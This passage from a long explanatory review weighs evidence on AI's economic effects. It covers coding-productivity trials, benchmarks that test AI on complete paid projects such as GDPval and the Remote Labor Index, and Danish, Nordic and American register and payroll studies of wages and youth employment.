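Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so those who expected a busy spring may have started sooner. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues treated October 2025 as the rollout date and found no effect, which makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely. They also found that engineers completed 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks without one. This is weaker evidence, because people with more code to write have more reason to open a coding tool. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

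In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similar developers one year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only about 30%.

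The 180% figure is easy to overinterpret even as a measure of coding, because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The least active developers did have the largest percentage gains. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is a better guide to the change in most of the code, and it is still a large effect.

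More code also means more to check. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. Because these quantities started from different levels, their growth rates do not show that the extra bugs outweighed the extra work. They do illustrate why counting pull requests or lines of code can overstate progress, a problem that also affects Kwa's estimate of research gains at Anthropic.

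### Why the results differ

METR found a slowdown in early 2025 even though its developers had better models than those in the Copilot trials, which had found gains. A more plausible explanation than the models is that METR's developers were more experienced. The 26% gain at the three companies is an average that includes many junior developers, while the estimate for Microsoft's senior developers was only 7% and very uncertain. METR's developers were more expert still, and some had maintained the code they worked on for years. The two results are therefore much closer than +26% and −19% suggest.

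The effect also depends on the task. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory trial in which developers with Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster. The training data probably included many such programs, and the developers had no existing code to work around.

The trials also measured different outcomes. The Copilot trials counted pull requests per week, which can rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces or work longer hours. Cui and colleagues think the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but they could not see the code. METR measured the time to finish a task fixed in advance, which avoids both problems but misses any benefit from tasks that developers would attempt only with AI. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants,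 with a typical study using five. They conclude that AI can help but that no simple result holds in every setting.

Newer models probably explain much of the change between METR's two trials. The ten returning developers were still experts, yet the estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a likely gain in less than a year. They were not a random selection of the original 16, and the withheld tasks make the size of the change uncertain. Separate evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found that the effect on commits among the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They found no similar rise for autocomplete in 2022, which ran on the same model throughout the period they studied.

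People who expect AGI to take decades have often cited the slowdown METR measured. It was good evidence about early 2025, when AI could not yet save experts time on their own projects, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The second trial suggests that this limitation was weakening within months.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

Finding people to work without AI was already somewhat difficult in 2023. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April of that year, because developers in the control group were asking for access. A company could still withhold the tool for several months then, but by late 2025 METR was asking people to give up something they already used every day.

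Programmers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but doesn't show how much faster it makes them. They may value it because it makes the work easier or more pleasant. The developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. People are least willing to take part in a trial when they are this confident in AI, which is also when a trial is most useful.

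METR is considering several ways around the problem. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the control condition. Researchers could assign fixed tasks so that developers can't withhold the ones AI helps with most, but those tasks may be less realistic. They could also have each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but more developers would probably refuse to join.

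Studies without random assignment face a similar problem, since it is hard to find programmers who don't use AI. This is partly why Demirer and colleagues drew their comparison group from the previous year. At Microsoft, engineers who never used the new agents had access to older versions of Copilot, including one that could act as an agent inside their code editor. The 24% gain is therefore an estimate of what the new agents added to those older tools, and the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger.

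## Tests of AI on complete paid projects

In the trials described so far, people did the job with help from AI. Other researchers have given AI models complete paid projects and asked people to judge the results. Slow adoption can't explain a model's failure in these tests, because no firm had to adopt anything. If models succeed at work that firms still pay people to do, slow adoption becomes a more likely explanation for the small effects in the economy.

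Both inferences have exceptions. A model can fail because researchers gave it poor tools, and it can succeed because they gave it information it would have to find itself in a real workplace. Partly for reasons like these, two tests from the fall of 2025 gave almost opposite impressions of what AI could do.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, among those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. They include editors, social workers and real estate brokers, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

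Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the professional's work against a model's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. When they preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

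A score of 50% on this measure is slightly short of parity, because ties count in the model's favor. If two equally good experts each won 40% of comparisons and tied the other 20%, each would score 60%. The scores also depend on the graders' taste, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Opus 4.1 did much better on slides and PDFs than on plain text, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat layout swayed the graders. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

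In updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons, which is above parity unless ties are very common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, gives no GDPval score. It instead reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* is by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Most of its 240 projects are past jobs that they bought from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours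 and $633.

The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would also agree about 95% of the time, so the high agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems.

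The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The table combines the first results, as reported in UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, with results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | Highest automation rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1%; GPT-5, 1.7% |
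| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3%; GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.8%; Claude Fable 5.1, 17.9% |

A rate of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, so the differences between the first models mean very little. The rise to 41.3% is too large to be due to chance, because that figure has a margin of error of about six points.

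The rise came from a better setup as well as better models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the failures in 2025 may have come from a weak setup. But someone hiring AI for a real project would want the best setup available, so the later figures are a better guide to what AI can do.

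### Why the two tests disagreed

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on long freelance projects than on short ones. Length may therefore not explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, even though the average freelance project took a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

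The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which an AI model can make by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects call for 3D models, architectural drawings, video or audio, which people make in specialized software that the AI models of 2025 operated poorly. In one project, a client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and untextured.

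GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs, and performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues left some of it out. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed instructions with the "underspecified" briefs of the freelance projects. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because Mazeika and colleagues also checked that each brief and its files were sufficient and excluded projects that required talking to the client.

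The Remote Labor Index's acceptance standard is more lenient than GDPval's in one respect. Work slightly worse than the professional's would lose on GDPval, but it could pass on the Remote Labor Index if a client would still take it. The client's standard is hard to meet mainly because one bad part can ruin a project. Suppose every project has four parts, all of which must be good, and success on one part doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each part right 40% of the time would complete 2.6% of projects. That rises to 13% if it gets each part right 60% of the time, and 41% at 80%.

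Real projects vary more than this example, but it shows how steady improvement can leave the automation rate near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025, when newer models produced better work than older ones, though almost all of it still failed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found gradual improvement across more than 6,000 text tasks that experienced workers evaluated, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. A low automation rate was therefore weak evidence that it would be a long time before AI could do this work.

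### When it pays to hand over a project

A success rate well below 100% can still save time. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed a simple procedure in which an expert asks the model for the work, checks it, and does the job herself if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, and ignoring the time needed to write the request:

expected time = time to check + (1 − success rate) × time to do the job alone

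Giving a project to an AI saves time only if the AI's success rate is higher than the time needed to check its work divided by the time a person would need to do the project alone. For an 11.5-hour freelance project that takes an hour to check, the threshold is about 9%. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, that hour of checking would have saved an average of 17 minutes of work. At 41.3%, it would save about 4 hours and 45 minutes.

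So in 2025 there was little reason to give AI whole projects of this kind, which can explain why few people did, even without a diffusion lag. Employment data through 2025 cover a period when the models failed almost all such projects. By November 2026 the best model was well past the threshold for saving time. The saving in money may be smaller, because a run that used Fable 5's full $150 budget would cost almost as much as the median freelancer.

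In office work, by contrast, an expert who spent an hour checking AI output on a seven-hour GDPval task, and did the task herself when the output failed, would already have saved about a third of her time on average at the 2025 success rate of 47.6%. For self-contained tasks like these, AI's limited ability alone is a poor explanation for small economic effects. But the calculation leaves out the work of writing a complete brief, which in many offices is a large part of the job.

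### Code that passes its tests

Human judgment is expensive, so most benchmarks use automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the code they write. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those tests with project maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*).

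The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the problems.

METR does not treat this as a basic limit on the agents' ability. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer whose code falls short gets comments and tries again. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result doesn't cover 2026 models. AI developers have since paid more attention to what maintainers want. On FrontierCode, a newer coding benchmark, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to follow each project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and produce "clean, mergeable code".

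Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change that developers agreed on after a long discussion, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. A benchmark score can therefore be too high or too low.

Automatic judging of freelance projects was far too generous. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A judge can catch the fake bathroom image only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which takes the same software skills the models lacked when they did the work. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for tracking progress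 than for estimating how much work AI can do.

### What even complete projects leave out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on all three, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. This caveat matters more as scores rise, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has reached 75.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

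These tests leave out, among other things, knowledge of a particular firm. An employee may know that the finance director hates pie charts, or that last year's figures contain an uncorrected error. Epoch AI has tried to include this kind of knowledge by testing models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points available.

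A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for an Epoch employee. This is good evidence that ability still limits what AI can do in at least some real jobs, because Epoch wanted the models to succeed and had no adoption problem. But the evidence comes from one small research organization, and a model that falls short of an employee may still do much of an employee's work.

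The tests also barely measure learning on the job, which some researchers consider the main ability models lack. A freelancer drawing her tenth floor plan for the same architect knows what he will reject, but a model on the Remote Labor Index starts each project without that history.

A test also doesn't make anyone responsible for the results. If a bracket breaks because an engineer's drawing was wrong, her client can demand a new drawing or sue her. A firm that uses a model's drawing must decide who bears that risk, and it may keep paying an engineer to check and sign the drawings even if the model makes fewer mistakes than she does. She would then keep her job for reasons that have little to do with what the model can do.

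## Danish tax and employment records

Trials and tests measure how AI affects particular tasks, but measuring its effect on pay and employment requires data on who uses AI and what those people earn. Economists can link these data in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about chatbots and followed the same people in government register data. They found no measurable effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) had reported the same result for the period up to June 2024.

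### The survey and the registers

Danes use generative AI about as much as Americans do. Danish employers can hire and fire cheaply, and most workers in the study negotiate with their employer every year, so a change in demand for labor should show up fairly quickly. The tax authorities record every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can link these records to people's answers to surveys it sends to their official digital mailboxes.

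Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which a chatbot could speed up at least one task. The occupations cover software development, IT support, marketing, journalism, law, teaching, accounting, financial advice, human resources, customer support and clerical work. Together they account for about a fifth of all hours worked in Denmark.

The researchers invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Most of the results come from the second survey, which about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed, or 22% of those invited. To test whether people less willing to respond would have answered differently, the researchers varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The larger prizes hardly changed the answers about AI. But they raised the response rate only from 20% to 23%, so this check is weak evidence about the large majority who never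 answered.

About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work. Use depended heavily on the employer:

| Employer's approach | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---:|---:|
| No encouragement, training or company chatbot | 41% | 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Users estimated that they saved an average of 3% of their working hours, from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. This is far below the savings in most trials, partly because trials study tasks that suit AI. The typical user in Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day and saved about 25 minutes on those days.

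### Comparing users with non-users

The first step was a simple comparison of pay within each occupation, adjusted for age, sex and experience. Compared with workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, chatbot users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged them and about 4% more if not.

Humlum and Vestergaard next looked at the same people before ChatGPT existed and found that the gaps were already there, so chatbots could not have caused them. They therefore used difference-in-differences, estimating for each month how much the pay gap between users and similar non-users had changed relative to November 2022. The change stayed close to zero, and the monthly estimates rule out effects on earnings larger than 3%. Users' pay had been growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, and after subtracting that trend, the researchers could rule out average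 effects above 2%. They also found no effect on hourly wages, hours or the chance of having a job.

The 3% limit is safer to rely on than the 2% one. For the 2% limit, the researchers estimated the trend over the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT's release, so the calculation counts part of any slowly growing effect as trend. If chatbots had raised users' pay steadily from nothing in November 2022 to 4% in December 2024, the calculation would have shown an effect of only about 2% for 2024.

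Pay did not measurably change even for people who used chatbots every day, had started within a year of ChatGPT's release, or worked for employers that offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot. It also did not measurably change for those who said they saved more than an hour on days when they used one, but those savings can be small over a week. Someone who saves 90 minutes once a week saves less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Estimates for smaller groups are also less precise, and for single occupations the 2025 version could generally rule out only effects above 6%.

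The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that workers chose whether to use chatbots. The result could be misleading if, for example, people who were falling behind at work after 2022 turned to chatbots for help. To reduce this problem, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared everyone whose employer encouraged chatbots with everyone else, regardless of who used them. Encouragement raised use by 36 percentage points, and pay still did not change. This comparison is more convincing because a company's age, size, productivity and ownership barely predict whether it encourages chatbots. It is also less sensitive, because a 2% effect on the extra users' pay would raise average pay by only 0.7%.

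### Comparing workplaces

Even if users' pay stayed the same, their employers might have needed fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after November 2022. They found no difference in how total hours changed, and could rule out a gap of more than 2%. Hiring and departures did not measurably change either, even where employers had also paid for training and a company chatbot.

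Workers aged 22 to 25 are a special concern because American payroll data show falling employment for this group in exposed occupations. Denmark has had a similar fall in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, law and marketing. The share of workers in this age group fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%. But it fell about as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. The researchers could rule out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, this gives an upper limit on how much of the fall they could explain:

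0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the fall. The researchers suggest that the wider economy may explain the rest, or that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace people, whether or not they had adopted it.

The workplace comparison is weaker evidence about heavy use of AI than its narrow margins of error suggest, because both groups of workplaces used chatbots. Encouragement raised the share of daily users by only about 14 percentage points. If employers needed 10% less labor from each daily user, total hours at the two kinds of workplace would differ by just 1.4%, which is within the margin of error. The 2025 version has a similar limitation because it compared workplaces by the share of staff who used chatbots. It ruled out effects above 1% for a 20-percentage-point difference in use, which corresponds to 5% between a workplace where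 nobody uses chatbots and one where everybody does.

The survey also missed some of the people AI might have harmed most. All respondents still worked in one of the 11 occupations in 2024, so the survey excluded any marketer who had lost her job in 2023 and left the profession. The registers partly solve this problem. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces from January 2021 to November 2022, including people who later left, and found no difference in their hours. But a company that had got rid of all its marketers by mid-2024 would still be missing from the marketing comparison.

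### New tasks and new occupations

Chatbots did change what some people did at work. About 8% of users whose employers had not promoted chatbots said the tools had led them to take on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% of users whose employers had. Roughly 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing things with AI, such as drafts and ideas, while 35% involved checking AI output or making sure people used AI properly, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing work.

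Humlum and Vestergaard see this as evidence that employers adapt to AI by reorganizing work, and they relate it to the J-curve, in which investment comes before measured gains. That may be right for a developer who adapts a coding assistant to her company's projects. But some of the new work only deals with problems that AI creates. Many teachers said they now had to detect homework that students had written with a chatbot, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI. Checking for such homework takes time without helping students learn more, and there is no reason to expect it to raise productivity later.

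The one difference the registers show is that users were more likely than non-users to have recently moved into their current occupation. By December 2024, this had raised users' hours in that occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest among IT support specialists and, to a lesser extent, office clerks, who need no formal license and can often choose their own tools. Users who switched occupations moved to better-paid ones on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

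There is only weak evidence that chatbots helped people qualify for better jobs. People who have just started an unfamiliar job have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so changing jobs may have led them to use chatbots. Before ChatGPT, the people who later used chatbots were no more likely than others to move into their current occupation. This makes it less likely that they are simply people who change jobs often, but it does not show whether the chatbot use or the job change came first. The 12-point figure is even harder to attribute to AI, because the comparison is with all other employed Danes, most of whom had not switched occupations. A fairer comparison would be with people who switched without using chatbots. The higher average pay of the new occupations accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points.

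### How the two versions differ

The 2025 and 2026 versions have the same main finding but explain it differently.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects on earnings ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
| Workplaces compared by | Share of staff using chatbots | Whether the employer encourages chatbots |
| Main explanation | Small time savings, little of which reaches pay | Employers reorganize work before pay or hours change |

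The 2026 version estimates 2023 and 2024 separately, which probably makes each estimate less precise and so widens the margin. The wider margin does not mean that an effect had started to appear. The 2026 version also adds the test for young workers, and its main text no longer estimates how much of the time saved reaches workers' pay.

The conclusions changed more between the two versions of the paper than the results did. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". In 2026, under the new title *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they argued that a transformation was already under way but that earnings and hours did not yet reflect it. Flat earnings are consistent with both accounts. The survey of new tasks provides some support for the 2026 account, but it can't show that the reorganization of work will eventually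 raise output.

Neither version tests predictions about AI after 2024. Both draw on evidence about chatbots that answer questions and draft text, and the registers end before coding agents came into wide use. The 2026 version contrasts its results with a forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made that forecast in 2025, after the period the registers cover. The study is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed Danish office work by the end of 2024, but people who expect AGI within five years could have predicted the same result.

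### Flat pay and productivity

The study does not measure productivity after ChatGPT's release because the available company accounts ended in 2022. It could still track pay, hours and jobs, but those records would not show whether a worker was getting more done for the same salary.

The pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated it by asking workers how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots had affected their earnings. Only 3% to 7% of the time saved turned into higher pay, with 7% where employers encouraged chatbot use. If an employee earning $60,000 saves 3% of her time and fills it with equally valuable work, the gain is worth $1,800 a year, of which she would receive between $54 and $126.

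This estimate comes from what workers believed, and the researchers warn that the registers are not precise enough to confirm it. The registers are too imprecise even to distinguish weak pass-through from a fairly normal rate. The 2025 version cites Swedish research in which workers received about 26% of changes in their own productivity and 10% of changes in their firm's. At 26%, the average time saving of 2.8% would raise pay by 0.7%, which is below the smallest effect that even the 2025 version could rule out. The registers do show that pay did not rise one for one with the time users thought they had saved.

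In a simple model of a competitive labor market, a worker who becomes more productive through her own efforts should earn more, because another employer would be willing to pay her more. If the gain comes from her employer's investment, the employer should keep it. Pay did not rise in either case. Humlum and Vestergaard consider several reasons:

- Workers may overestimate how much time they save.
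- Employers may be reluctant to reward the use of tools that they have not endorsed.
- Workers may value chatbots because they make the job easier or more interesting, and accept the same pay.

Users may also spend the time they save on less valuable work. About 85% of users who saved time spent some of it on other tasks, but nobody measured the value of those tasks.

Rigid pay probably isn't the whole explanation. National agreements mostly set Danish teachers' pay, while software developers negotiate theirs at their own firm, and neither group saw a measurable change. Even among similar workers in the 11 occupations, the standard deviation of changes in earnings was about 30 percentage points over two years, so employers had plenty of room to reward people who became more productive.

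Almost 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, which makes it less likely that large gains for some workers and large losses for others canceled out. But employees seldom know what raise they would have received without AI, so their answers are weak evidence about small effects.

### Effects on people who do not use AI

Comparing users with non-users misses any harm that AI does to both. If companies write their own advertisements with ChatGPT instead of hiring marketing agencies, for example, agencies could lose customers whether or not they use chatbots themselves.

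Humlum and Vestergaard have some evidence against large effects of this kind. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did about as well as non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. The researchers also built a model of the labor market in which AI affects non-users only by changing the pay or employment of users and their workplaces. Since those had not changed, the model implies almost no effect on non-users.

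The stable share of hours is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't depend on who used AI. The model is less helpful because it assumes that AI affects the labor market only when workers use it. This leaves out employers that freeze hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, which is one of the researchers' own suggested explanations for the fall in jobs for young people.

### Danish firms that adopted AI early

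Later records are less reassuring about employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. It identified them from an official survey of companies' IT use and linked them to monthly payroll records up to late 2025.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger than others and to employ more people in exposed occupations. The researchers therefore compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, then measured how much further adopters had fallen below trend than non-adopters. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. If non-adopters had stayed on trend, an 11% gap would mean that an adopting firm on course for 60 employees had about 53.

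The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. It was also much larger in the jobs that AI could most affect, where employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the slowdown was clearest among younger and more highly educated workers. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said that the transformation the bank expected from AI "has begun in Denmark".

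These findings are in some tension with Humlum and Vestergaard's, probably for several reasons. The gap at adopting firms in the central bank's study nearly doubled after the two-year mark, and the earlier study's data end in December 2024. Bonin and colleagues also compared the first firms to use AI with firms that had not adopted it, whereas many workers in the earlier study's comparison group used chatbots on their own initiative. Company size may matter too. The central bank's researchers found no gap at large firms, and the earlier study's workplace comparison probably gives more weight to large workplaces because it relies on answers from individual workers.

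The central bank's method also has a weakness, because small firms that try new technology early are often growing fast, and fast growth rarely lasts. A firm that grew by 20% a year before 2023 would probably have fallen behind that path even without AI. This could account for part of the gap, but it explains less well why employment fell so much further behind in exposed occupations than in others.

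If the adopters produced as much as before with 11% fewer people than expected, their output per worker would be about 12% higher. If they hired less because they had lost customers, output per worker might not have risen. Wages did not change in either study, but employment changed in the later one, which is another reason not to treat pay as a measure of AI's effect on production.

The effect on jobs in Denmark as a whole is still small. Bonin and colleagues found that the AI-adopting firms that are shrinking employ too few people to affect national employment. Industries highly exposed to AI have lost jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of that loss. Krogstrup said people who would have joined the adopting firms seem to have found work elsewhere.

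### Finland and Norway

Studies of other Nordic countries compare occupations by their exposure to AI, because those countries' registers do not record who uses it. These studies can detect a fall in demand that affects users and non-users in the same occupation, but they cannot tell the two groups apart.

*Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2025) uses data on all wage earners in Finland for the two years after ChatGPT's release. It uses a version of difference-in-differences that gives most weight to the less exposed occupations whose earlier trends best match those of the exposed ones. Neither wages nor employment changed significantly. However, the working-paper version found that wages grew faster in exposed occupations, so the wage result seems sensitive to the data or the method.

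Results for young workers differ between countries. CEFAU's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages*, a research brief from Aarhus University in Denmark, reports that total employment did not fall after ChatGPT's release, but that significantly fewer young people and more people over 50 worked in exposed occupations. In *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis with Finland's national income register and found no sign that AI was displacing young workers.

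Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used three methods and also found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. If using AI were enough to push young people out of exposed jobs, Norway should have been among the first countries where this happened. The fall in Denmark may therefore have other causes, or AI may reduce hiring only in some kinds of firm, as the central bank's results suggest.

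## American payroll records and the gap for young workers

The Finnish analysis of young workers repeated an American one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to track employment by age and occupation. They found that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Nobody in the payroll study controlled who got AI, unlike in the study of customer support agents, which Erik Brynjolfsson also led.

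### What "19% below" means

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that the staff of new ADP clients would not look like new hires. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

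Setting employment in November 2022 to 100, the figures for workers aged 22 to 25 are roughly:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would also have reached 110. The shortfall is (110 − 89) / 110, or 19%.

Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations fell by 11%, and almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The 19% figure is therefore not the share of young workers in the exposed occupations who lost their jobs. Some of the growth could be a side effect of the fall. If a graduate becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer, employment is one lower in the exposed group and one higher in the other, and both changes widen the gap.

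The gap is also small compared with the whole workforce. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks a similar sample of ADP firms, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022. About 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire difference of 21 points, the missing jobs would come to:

7.4% × 57% × 21% = 0.9% of all jobs in the sample

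Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. A gap of this size could matter a lot to people leaving college and still barely show up in national employment figures.

### Why the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and 16%, but those figures measured something different from the 19%, so the three together don't show a steady rise. The 13% used data to July 2025, and the 16%, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 version, used data to September 2025. Both came from a regression that compared exposure groups within the same firm. If a bank cut all its hiring by 10% because it was short of money, that cut would not affect the estimate, which would reflect only whether the bank's young programmers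 did worse than, say, its young maintenance workers.

The 19% figure has no such adjustment. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points, not six, over the following 11 months.

The within-firm results became less consistent in the 2026 revision, for which the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and filled in some missing occupations. Under the August 2025 rules for selecting firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (close to percentages for changes this small) and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed group grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and remained significant. Under looser rules, the declines are 6.8 log points for the most exposed group and 11.3 for the second, both significant.

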